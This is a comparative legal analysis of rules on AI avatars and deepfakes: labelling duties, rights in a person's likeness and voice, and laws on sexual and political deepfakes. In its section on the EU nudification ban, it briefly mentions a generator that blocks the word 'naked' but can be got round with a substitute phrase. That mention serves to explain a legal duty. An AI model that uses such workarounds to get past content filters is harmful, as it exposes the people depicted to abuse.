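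Users can decline that visible label, so a shop in California can generate an avatar without one and not breach the Act. In the EU, the deepfake rule would require the shop to disclose that the avatar is AI-generated.

In amendment AB 853, the legislature moved the Act's starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, in line with the EU. Under the same amendment, large online platforms must, from 1 January 2027, show users any information about a file's origin that the file carries in a recognised format. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users embed such information in what they record. A genuine photograph could then carry evidence that a camera took it, which is useful because the lack of an AI label doesn't prove that an image is real.

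Two other state laws cover conversations with bots. Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. Utah generally requires businesses to tell customers they are talking to AI only if they clearly ask, but people in some regulated professions must disclose high-risk uses from the start.

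### One presenter in three cities

Suppose a cosmetics shop rents a photorealistic AI presenter from a software company. The woman on screen resembles no specific real person. AI generates her face, voice and words, and she answers viewers' typed questions. The shop streams to Hangzhou, Berlin and New York on the same day and keeps a recording to use later as an advertisement.

| Viewer in | Who must label | With what words | When and for how long |
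|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, under current rules | The software company and the shop; the platform checks | Words identifying the content as AI-generated | At the start and near the player; in a sales stream, viewers need continuing notice |
| Hangzhou, under the April draft | The software company, the shop and the platform | A notice containing 数字人 | From start to finish, in the area where the presenter appears |
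| Berlin | The software company discloses the AI conversation; the shop discloses the deepfake | No fixed words; the EU icon is optional | By each viewer's first exposure, with later notices for people who join late |
| New York | The business that produces the advertisement, if it knows about the presenter | No fixed words, but they must disclose a synthetic performer | Conspicuously, with no set duration |

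The shop must follow the EU rules even if it has no office there, because it directs the stream at viewers in Germany. It can't claim that the presenter is obviously artificial, since the public can talk to a presenter who looks human. It can't use the lighter rule for creative works, because the purpose is to sell cosmetics. Since the shop keeps the recording, the software company can't rely on the allowance for live content that disappears.

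In New York, the shop probably has to label both the stream and the recording because each promotes a product. If the software company's generator is large enough and Californians can use it, California's Act also requires the hidden disclosure in the recording wherever the shop shows it, including in New York.

No short phrase would work well everywhere. A viewer in Berlin might not understand from "digital human" that AI generated the picture, while "AI-generated" lacks the characters 数字人, which Article 13 would require. A permanent notice combining those characters with "AI-generated presenter" in the viewer's language would probably satisfy the requirements for visible labels in all three cities. The software company would still need to add the hidden marks.

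### The same presenter with a live performer

Now suppose the software company replaces the language model with an actress in a motion-capture suit. She speaks every word in her own voice and answers the questions herself. Viewers still see the same invented woman.

In Hangzhou, the April draft would still require the 数字人 ("digital human") notice throughout, because its definition of a digital human includes figures driven by a real person. The existing AI labelling measures would apply only if AI still produced the picture or altered the voice.

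In Berlin, the answer depends on the software. Article 50(1) probably no longer applies, because viewers are talking with a human and the European Commission excludes people who only use AI tools to help them communicate. If ordinary animation software draws the figure from the actress's movements, there is no AI-generated content to mark or disclose. The guidelines give a "rendered frame" as an example of material that does not have to be marked. But if AI replaces her face in the live picture, the content is AI-manipulated, and the shop must again disclose a deepfake.

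Two streams could therefore look identical to viewers in Berlin but have different labels. The EU's Digital Services Act partly remedies this. It lists prominent marking of deceptive images, whatever technology made them, among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks. But a platform may choose other measures, so viewers are not guaranteed a label.

New York's law could still apply. The phrase "a software algorithm" seems broad enough to include motion-capture animation, and the figure looks like a performer whom nobody can identify. The shop could reply that the statute covers figures that merely give the impression of a human performance, whereas here a human is performing. The wording somewhat favours applying the law, because the test is what the figure is intended to look like, not who controls it. If the avatar had the actress's own recognisable face, it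 would not be a synthetic performer.

California's Act applies only if generative AI helps to make the image or sound. So the April draft is the only one of these texts that clearly covers the performer-driven avatar regardless of what software the company uses.

### Constant labels and exceptions

A constant label makes the most sense where the figure is used to persuade people. Viewers join and leave a sales stream at any time, and other users may repost short clips of it. A notice that stays beside the presenter's face will usually be visible to anyone who sees only part of the stream or a clip. Officials can also easily check for the notice by taking a screenshot at any point.

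An exception for obvious cases lets a company decide what is obvious, even though it may profit from being wrong. For example, a seller who wants customers to trust a lifelike presenter has a reason to think everybody already knows she is artificial. The European Commission limits this risk by interpreting the exception narrowly, but each company still has to judge what its own audience will recognize, which Article 13 does not require.

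But people may stop noticing a label that appears everywhere. The guidelines warn about this "banner blindness", and a later section considers the evidence on whether labels work. A virtual singer's fans also learn very little from a constant notice, because they already know she is virtual. In a film, the notice would cover part of every shot with information that an opening title could give once.

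Nobody will mistake a cartoon shop assistant with blue hair for a filmed person, so labelling it a "digital human" adds almost nothing. But customers may still wonder whether a person is answering their questions. Article 50(1) addresses that uncertainty, so a provider would be unwise to skip the notice just because the face is a drawing. New York's law would probably not apply, because the figure doesn't give the impression of a human performer.

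The first draft of the EU code also suggested a constant label for real-time video, in the form of an unobtrusive icon, and a disclaimer at the start, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes*. The CAC has good reason to keep its constant notice for sales and advice, but for films, plays and concerts it could allow a notice at the start or in the credits, as the EU does.

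An exception for creative work would need a clear boundary, because advertisers also call their work creative. The EU decides case by case whether an advertisement is evidently creative or fictional, which leaves room for dispute. The CAC could avoid much of that dispute by denying the exception to anything that sells a product. It could also require a few more words in the notice to show whether a person or an AI system is speaking.

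## Who may make a digital copy of a real person?

Labeling a presenter as artificial doesn't give anyone permission to copy a real person's face or voice. Chinese and European law treat the right to grant that permission mainly as a personal right, which people keep even after they license the use of their face or voice. American states treat it more like property, which people can often sell or leave to their heirs.

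### Rights in a face and a voice under China's Civil Code

The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, gives everyone, famous or not, rights in their likeness. A likeness is an image by which others can recognise a particular person. Under Article 1019, nobody may make, use or publish one without consent, or forge one with information technology. Article 1023 applies the same rules to voices. The main exceptions cover necessary uses such as news reporting, teaching and research.

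People can license their likeness, but Article 992 of China's Civil Code stops them from giving up the right to it, transferring that right or leaving it to their heirs. An actress who lets a studio use her face in a film, for example, keeps the right to her face and can't sell that right to the studio.

The Legal Daily reporter 孙 (2026) writes in *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* that some producers of AI dramas sign licences with performers for their digital doubles, and others design characters that resemble nobody. Others blend celebrities' faces or clone their voices without asking. In March 2026, more than 20 voice actors at one dubbing company publicly forbade anyone to collect their voices for AI training or synthesis without authorisation.

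### The Beijing voice case

The Beijing Internet Court ruled on this kind of copying in April 2024. A voice artist had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave recordings to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. Resellers supplied the product to an app, and the artist found the synthetic voice in other people's videos.

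The companies had permission to use the recordings, but the court held that this did not allow them to turn the voice into an AI product. It also held that an artificial voice falls within the artist's rights if listeners can link it to the artist by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The media company and the software company had to pay 250,000 yuan. The businesses that had bought the product owed no damages because they were not at fault.

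The ruling affects owners of old recordings. For example, an audiobook publisher may own thousands of hours of a narrator's recordings and still need the narrator's consent before making a synthetic voice from them.

### What the Supreme People's Court added in September 2026

The Supreme People's Court's guidelines of 7 September, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), are a judicial policy document. The lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they create no new law but carry considerable authority in practice. A claimant must normally show that the defendant was at fault. Judges weigh factors such as how far the defendant could foresee and control the harm.

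Under Article 4, a person can sue anyone who generates a recognisable AI avatar of them without consent and then uses or publishes it. A similar rule covers anyone who trains AI on a person's voice and produces a recognisable imitation. It is a separate wrong if the copy is made to say false things or behave badly, and this harms the person's reputation.

The voice rule may leave a gap. A company could hire someone to impersonate a singer and train its system on those recordings, without using the singer's own voice. The singer could still rely on the Civil Code, but Article 4 would not clearly support the claim.

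Blending software extracts fragments from many people's faces and combines them into a new one. Yangcheng Evening News, in *模特自述遭AI融脸* (2026), reported that a model called Qihai had complained about the AI drama 《桃花簪》. Its generated faces closely matched Qihai's proportions and even moles, but were not identical to Qihai's face. The legal test is whether others can recognise the person. One borrowed nose would rarely meet that test, but the proportions and moles together might.

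Qihai would also struggle to prove whose photographs went into the system. In copyright cases, a developer who denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). Article 4 has no such rule for faces, though one would be just as useful.

Article 6 lets developers train models, within reasonable limits, on personal information that is already lawfully public, unless the person has expressly refused. They still need consent where training would significantly affect someone's rights. The intellectual property lawyer 游云庭 (2026), in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, doubts that this settles the matter for faces and voices. Chinese data law requires separate consent (consent for one specific use, not bundled with other terms) for sensitive information, which includes biometric data. 游 says this could mean that every face and voice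 needs separate consent, or that an ordinary photograph becomes sensitive only if someone uses it to identify a person or in a degrading way. 游 thinks the court favours the second reading but can't say so openly because the statute is strict, which would give developers a reason not to disclose what they train on.

Article 7 of the guidelines extends the Civil Code's notice procedure to AI providers. A provider that doesn't act promptly on a notice becomes liable for the damage. Acting on a notice is harder for an AI provider than for a video platform, because deleting one file doesn't stop the system from making another. The provider may have to block the prompts that produce the copy.

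Under Article 8, a victim can ask for an urgent court order when waiting for a judgment would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court can direct the order at the user who made the copy, the platform that carries it or the AI provider. In China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University stresses that such an order must not go further than necessary. For example, a judge could make a company block one singer's voice without making it close its whole voice service.

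### Article 7 of the April draft

The Civil Code and the court guidelines mostly help after someone has made a copy. Article 7 of the April draft would apply earlier, requiring a company to get a person's separate consent before using their sensitive personal information for modelling, generating an image or constructing a scene. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian would have to consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

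黄 warns retailers that an ordinary endorsement contract with a celebrity does not imply a right to train, copy and operate the celebrity's avatar. Face scans, voice recordings and data on a performer's movements or speech habits will probably count as sensitive information. If an agency signs on a performer's behalf, the retailer also has to work out how to get the performer's own separate consent.

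When the person withdraws consent, the draft would require the company to delete the personal information and not keep it in any form. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the company would also have to deregister the avatar "unless otherwise agreed". 段 and colleagues describe the duty to deregister but don't mention that exception. The exception could matter a lot, because companies write most of these contracts.

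On a broad reading, a company could have every performer agree in advance that it may keep the avatar after they withdraw consent, which would leave the right to withdraw with little effect. On a narrower reading, the parties could agree only on how the company gives up the avatar, for instance after a month's notice or by handing it over to the performer. The narrower reading fits better with the duty to delete, since an avatar that still has the performer's face contains the performer's personal information. It also fits the Personal Information Protection Law, which ranks above the draft and lets people withdraw their consent.

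The draft also protects well-known pen names, stage names and online names. A company would therefore risk breaking the rules if it gave an avatar a famous streamer's username, even if the avatar had a different face. Article 1017 of the Civil Code already protects such names when their use would confuse the public.

The draft has separate rules on using the likeness of dead people, and existing law already gives their families a remedy. Under Article 994 of the Civil Code, the dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over an infringement, and other close relatives can sue if none of these is alive. The court guidelines apply this to unauthorised avatars of the dead. The Code sets no term in years, so private protection effectively lasts as long as there are close relatives to claim it.

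### The American right of publicity

American law has long let famous people sell the right to use their image. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a dispute between two companies that both wanted to use baseball players' photographs to sell gum, a federal appeals court held that players had a "right of publicity", separate from privacy, which let them grant one company exclusive use of their pictures. Many states now recognise this right in statutes or court decisions, but its scope varies.

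It can cover imitation even when no data is copied. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an advertising agency hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to sound like her in a car commercial. A federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful in California. The same reasoning would help a singer challenge the system described above, which was trained on an impersonator.

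Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. Under its most unusual provision, a company can be liable for supplying software whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorisation. This would probably exclude a general video generator but cover an app sold specifically for cloning singers. Record companies with exclusive contracts can also sue on their artists' behalf.

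California's AB 2602 deals with performers who do sign a contract but don't understand what it allows. It makes a digital replica clause unenforceable if the replica would replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the terms for the performer. The law would therefore protect a background actor who signs a vague standard form without advice, but not a star whose lawyer negotiated an equally vague clause.

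California's AB 1836 covers dead people whose likeness has commercial value. Anyone who puts a digital replica of such a person in a film, programme or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000. Earlier state law mostly concerned products and advertising, which left film-makers much freer.

A 2021 New York law protects performers who lived in the state when they died. It originally let producers of some works avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer, and an amendment signed in December 2025 strengthened the requirement for the heirs' consent. An older state privacy law requires written consent to use a living person's likeness in advertising or trade.

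The federal NO FAKES Act would create a nationwide right against unauthorised digital replicas, but it is still a bill. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The 2025 text would bar living people from selling the right and limit each licence to ten years. It would also require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas once notified. State replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's and California's, would remain in force.

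### Data protection and Denmark's proposal

The EU has no single right of publicity. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings of an identifiable living person, so a company needs a legal basis to build an avatar from those recordings. That basis can be the person's consent, which they can withdraw at any time, or a contract with them. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though member states may.

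National laws on personality rights fill some of the gaps. In August 2025, a Berlin court awarded a German voice actor €4,000 after a YouTube channel used an AI imitation of the actor's voice in two videos. The court based the sum on what a licence would have cost.

Denmark's government proposed a more direct rule in 2025, as an amendment to the Copyright Act. It would ban publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent, even if the person was not a performer. A separate rule would protect artists' performances. Satire and parody would generally remain lawful. The government planned for the amendment to start on 31 March 2026, but it may not have been adopted, so a company should check the current Danish statute before relying on these terms.

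Copyright law is an odd place for this right, because nobody creates their own face the way an author writes a novel. But it has a practical advantage, because platforms already have procedures for removing material after copyright complaints.

| Rule | Who has the right | What needs permission | How long it lasts | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Civil Code | Everyone | Making, using or publishing a recognisable likeness; imitating a voice | Life; close relatives can sue afterwards | Necessary news, teaching, research and public-interest uses |
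| April draft, Article 7 | Anyone whose sensitive information a company uses | Modelling, image generation and scene construction | Until the person withdraws consent | The parties may agree otherwise about deregistration |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Everyone | Public use of a voice or likeness; tools made mainly for unauthorised copying | Life plus 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues | News, commentary, satire and other constitutionally protected speech |
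| California's AB 2602 | People who contract to provide services | Replicas that replace their work in person | No fixed term; covers new performances from 2025 | Specific terms, or negotiation by a lawyer or union |
| California's AB 1836 | Heirs of people with a commercially valuable likeness | Replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings | 70 years after death | News, satire, documentaries and biographical works |
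| New York's law on dead performers | Heirs of performers who lived in New York | Replicas in certain productions and performances | 40 years after death | News, commentary, satire and parody |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone | Publishing realistic replicas; tools designed mainly to make them | Life plus 10 years, renewable to 70 | News, documentaries, commentary and satire |
| GDPR | Living people | Using personal data, unless another legal basis applies | Life | Purely personal use; national exemptions for journalism and art |
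| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Everyone | Publishing realistic digital imitations | Life plus 50 years | Satire, parody and social criticism, within limits |

### A presenter who leaves

Suppose Lin hosts shopping livestreams for a cosmetics company. She signs a five-year licence for an avatar with her face and voice. Two years later, she joins a competitor and withdraws her consent. The company still has the live avatar, the scans and voice model behind it, and 300 old sales clips in its online shop.

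Lin can already use two Chinese laws. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, she can withdraw consent and ask the company to delete her data. Under Article 1022 of the Civil Code, she can end a fixed-term likeness licence early if she has a legitimate reason and gives reasonable notice. If she is responsible for that reason, she may have to compensate the company for its losses. A new job alone might not be a legitimate reason, but her case would be stronger if the avatar were selling products she now considers harmful.

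The April draft would strengthen her position. The company would have to take the live avatar offline, deregister it, and then delete the scans and her voice model. If it had also used her recordings to train a model shared by many avatars, removing her contribution would be much harder, and the ban on keeping data "in any form" doesn't clearly specify how to do it. 黄 advises companies to agree in advance on what will happen to model parameters and old material.

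It is less clear whether the company must remove the 300 clips. Withdrawal doesn't make its earlier use unlawful, so Lin can't demand damages for the two years in which she consented. But the company is still using her face while the clips remain in the shop, so it would be wise to remove them. It can't directly control copies that strangers have reposted, and Lin would have to send notices to the platforms. A contract could set a notice period and divide the costs, but on the narrower reading of Article 7 it couldn't entitle the company to keep running the avatar.

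In California, the company could probably keep everything for the remaining three years. Leaving a job doesn't end a valid licence unless the contract says so. California's privacy law lets people ask larger businesses to delete data collected from them, but a business may keep what it needs to perform its contract with that person. Lin's best argument would rest on AB 2602. Under that law, if she had no lawyer or union and the clause just permitted "any use of her image", the company couldn't enforce it for the avatar's new performances. The argument would fail if her own lawyer had negotiated a contract that listed specific uses.

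Tennessee law would also generally hold Lin to a valid licence. The NO FAKES bill would too if she had signed a written licence that described the intended uses, since five years is within the bill's limit.

In Berlin, the result depends on the legal basis the company chose under the GDPR for using Lin's data. If it relied on consent, Lin could withdraw that consent even if a contract said otherwise. The company would then have to stop using her data and erase it, unless another legal ground applied. If it relied on the licence contract instead, she would have no consent to withdraw, and the company could argue that it still needed her data to perform the contract.

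A German employment case shows how a court might balance the interests. In 2015 the Federal Labour Court considered a promotional film that briefly showed an employee who later left the company. The court held that the employee's consent did not automatically expire when the job ended, and that withdrawing it required a plausible reason. The decision predates the GDPR, and the film was a fixed record. Lin's avatar can say new things every day, including about her new employer's products, so she has a much better reason to object.

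Denmark's proposal mainly addresses people who never agreed to an imitation. Because Lin agreed to one, her dispute would first depend on what her licence permits and on the GDPR.

### Personal right or tradable property

One argument for a personal right that people can't sign away is that someone who licenses an avatar can't foresee every sentence it will speak over the next five years. A photographer's model, by contrast, knows when she signs roughly what a photograph will show. Employers also have more bargaining power than most presenters, so a right that people can sign away may protect mainly those who can afford lawyers.

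Treating a likeness as property has advantages for performers too. A brand will pay more for an avatar it can count on for five years than for one it could lose next week. An exclusive licence also gives a record company a reason to pursue people who clone its singer, which the singer may not have the money to do alone. And an actor can leave the right to her children, which gives them an income and control over what studios do with her face.

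But if the right to copy a person is property, someone else can own it. If a young singer could sell every future use of her voice, a later owner could make a digital copy of it sing songs she despises. Long protection after death may also burden film-makers and historians, especially when they need permission from distant heirs. The exceptions for biography and commentary reduce that problem, but producers still have to judge whether a court would apply them.

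An unrestricted right to withdraw consent also has drawbacks. Suppose an actress agrees to let a studio complete her last scenes with a replica. If she could withdraw a week before the release, the studio might have to abandon the work of hundreds of other people, and she could use that threat to demand more money. Her permission should normally remain in force for a finished work.

An avatar that keeps producing new speech needs a different rule. Article 1022 of the Civil Code is a sensible model because it lets a person end the agreement for a good reason but can make them pay for the resulting losses. The final version of Article 7 could combine that right with AB 2602's requirement that contracts describe the intended uses specifically. It should also limit "unless otherwise agreed" to practical matters such as notice periods and finished works, so that employers cannot use the phrase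 to keep producing new speech with a former employee's avatar.

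## How do the laws deal with sexual and political deepfakes?

China, the United States and many European countries punish people who publish realistic sexual deepfakes of others. Their laws differ much more on political deepfakes. American courts protect mockery of politicians and even some lies about them. European countries restrict some of this speech, and China bans a wide range of political content whether or not it deceives anyone.

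### The offence in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image or video, made or altered with any software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must prove that they did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting. Prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image is not "a matter of public concern".

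If the victim is under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. Images that count as child pornography fall under other federal laws.

The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, even if the blackmailer never posts it. The Act does not cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it private.

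The word "indistinguishable" in the Act may leave a gap. A publisher could stamp "AI-generated" across a fake nude and argue that nobody would mistake it for a real photograph. A prosecutor could answer that the body still looks real, but the Act doesn't settle the point. California's civil law on sexual deepfakes expressly rules out a disclaimer as a defence. This rule is better because a labelled image can still humiliate its victim.

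### The victim's notice and the 48-hour deadline

Suppose a teacher finds a fake nude of herself on a public forum. Under the Act, she can send the forum a signed notice that identifies the image, gives her contact details and briefly states her good-faith belief that she did not consent to it. Someone she authorises can also send it for her. The forum must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours.

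The forum must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped or recoloured version is not identical, so the teacher would probably have to send another notice for it.

This duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host content from their users, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It exempts email services, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper site with a comment section.

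The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The Act gives the teacher no right to sue a forum that ignores her request, but she can complain to the FTC.

### Enforcement so far

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their notice systems. That day, the FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty and opened a complaints website. It had already sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and Discord. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the agency had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC tells companies that it is investigating violations and that each one can cost them up to $53,088.

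The criminal part of the Act has applied since May 2025. The first person convicted under it was James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed several women with calls, threats, and real and AI-made sexual images. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, reports that he had installed more than 24 AI platforms on a phone. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

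Strahler's sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for a deepfake alone, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The maximum for publishing a forgery is far below 15 years. The case is still important for victims in Ohio, which Cole notes had no state law specifically on deepfakes.

### Can people abuse the notices?

Online speech advocates and constitutional lawyers have warned that people could use the 48-hour rule to censor lawful material. For example, an adult performer's former partner could falsely claim to represent her and demand that a platform remove videos she published willingly. The platform would have two days to find out who is in the videos, who sent the notice and whether the performer consented.

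The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes removal the safer choice for platforms. A platform is immune from claims over removing lawful material if it acted in good faith on facts that made the material look unlawful, but it risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image up. American copyright law has a similar notice system, but the Act lacks that law's provisions letting the person who posted the material send a counter-notice and making those who knowingly send false notices liable for damages.

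The removal duty is also broader than the crime. Prosecutors must show that an image is not a matter of public concern, but the section on removal notices has no such condition. A politician could therefore demand the removal of an intimate image that a newspaper had good reason to publish. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, which added to critics' fears.

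Supporters can reply that speed matters more here than in copyright, because a platform can restore a video it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall a fake nude after thousands of people have saved it. The Act also applies only to intimate images, platforms can reject incomplete notices, and the FTC punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply".

These are good reasons for a short deadline, but not for letting false notices go unpunished. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, let posters contest a removal afterwards, and penalize people who send notices they know to be false.

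### State laws

At the end of 2025, 28 US states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a tracker run by the advocacy group Public Citizen. More than 40 states had laws on sexual deepfakes, though some of those laws protect only children. Both totals may have grown in 2026.

California's civil law on sexual deepfakes lets victims sue the person who made or shared the image. A victim who can't prove a financial loss can claim up to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A 2025 amendment made it easier to sue businesses that knowingly keep a deepfake pornography site running, such as a payment company that continues to serve the site after receiving evidence of what the site does.

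Minnesota's nudification law allows the state to fine technology companies that enable users to create fake nude images of real people. The harm starts when somebody makes the image, so banning the tools can prevent injuries that a removal notice only limits. But the same software can have lawful uses, which makes the ban harder to draft.

**Minnesota's election deepfake law** makes it a crime to share a deepfake without the consent of the person shown, with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The sharer must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly ignore the possibility, and it must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* describes the law as covering the 90 days before an election. Lawmakers amended the law in 2024 to tie this period to party conventions and absentee voting.

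### Why California lost in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, published a parody advertisement that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and signed two election deepfake laws that September. Kohls challenged them in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X, Rumble (a video site) and *The Babylon Bee* (a satirical site) brought related claims.

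California's AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and people who received a deceptive deepfake sue anyone who distributed it around an election. It allowed satirical videos only if they carried a disclaimer as large as the largest other text in the video. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of the law, noting that the required disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. Mendez held that California could have used less restrictive means, such as promoting fact-checks and relying on existing defamation law.

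California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes after users reported them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge Mendez ruled against the law on 5 August 2025 on the basis of Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. Mendez therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

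A narrower version of AB 2839 might survive a court challenge if, for instance, it covered only lies about when and where to vote. A narrower AB 2655 would still conflict with Section 230 if it made platforms liable for users' posts, and only Congress could fully remove that obstacle.

### The Minnesota cases

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law. She found that it probably did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies, because no reasonable person would believe them, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for an urgent court order. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026.

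X sued separately. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that Judge Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let its Section 230 claim continue. X lost that claim in December 2025. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the company had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with intent to influence an election, so the law did not threaten it.

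Minnesota's election law survived because the challengers were late or outside its reach, and none of these rulings found it constitutional. A candidate whom the state prosecuted would have neither problem and could use the reasoning from California.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has challenged Minnesota's nudification law. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to one, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued five days before then, more than 11 weeks after the law was enacted. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge's view that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported on 4 September that the state can fine companies while the case continues.

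Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but considers Minnesota's law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the state had a better case than California, because fake intimate images are easier to restrict than political speech. Both could be right, because a state has a much stronger reason to stop fake nudes than false campaign videos, but a court can still reject a law that also covers harmless images.

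Even laws on sexual material have constitutional limits. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faced charges of producing and distributing the material.

### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The European Union's Digital Omnibus added a ban on "nudification" systems to the AI Act. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, including fully synthetic material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

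The bans cover more than apps sold for undressing people. A company also may not market a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical changes. Suppose a generator blocks the word "naked" but reliably undresses people when users type a well-known substitute phrase. The company must fix this, because under the law it is expected to plan for foreseeable workarounds and correct reported misuse.

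Under the EU ban, a deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental output is not a violation. Private individuals are not deployers, so the ban does not cover a teenager who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. It does apply to the company behind the app, while the teenager's conduct is a matter for national criminal law.

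*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms face the lower of the two.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit from just before the ban, suggests how much work is left. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight had manipulated images still online, and 22 were named on pages beside a link to a nudification tool. Many other results were old search records whose content had disappeared or may never have existed. The paper describes all 50 as "affected by deepfake pornography", a phrase that therefore covers very different situations.

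The audit still supports their main criticism. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, and the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to very large platforms. Most sites in the audit are small, and they are often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility. That could work better than another duty on the sites, because an anonymous operator can ignore a regulator but still needs somebody to host the site and process payments.

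### Italian and British offences

Italy has had a specific deepfake offence since October 2025. Article 612-quater of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who causes someone unjust harm by sharing AI-falsified images, video or voices of them without their consent, if the material can mislead people about whether it is genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison. The offence also covers non-sexual material, such as a cloned voice that appears to confess to a crime.

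The laws in England and Wales focus on intimate images but apply earlier. Sharing a fake intimate image of someone without their consent has been a specific offence since January 2024. Creating one of an adult, or asking someone else to, has also been a crime since February 2026, even if nobody publishes it. New British rules also require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues.

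An EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply.

### How Chinese law reaches the same conduct

China relies mainly on its obscenity laws. Making or spreading obscene material for profit can lead to life imprisonment in the most serious cases. Spreading it without profit can lead to up to two years in prison. In less serious cases, police can detain people for up to 15 days without a criminal trial under the public security law, whose revised version took effect in January 2026.

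The obscenity rules protect public morality, so the consent of the person shown makes no difference. A couple who publish their own explicit video can break the law just like someone who fakes one of a stranger. But a fake picture of a colleague in her underwear might not be obscene. Police could still treat it as an insult or an invasion of privacy, and the colleague could sue under the Civil Code's rules on likeness.

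Under China's deep synthesis provisions, companies that supply the tools must also review what users type in and what the system produces, and act against illegal results. China thus required safeguards in image generators almost four years before the EU's ban.

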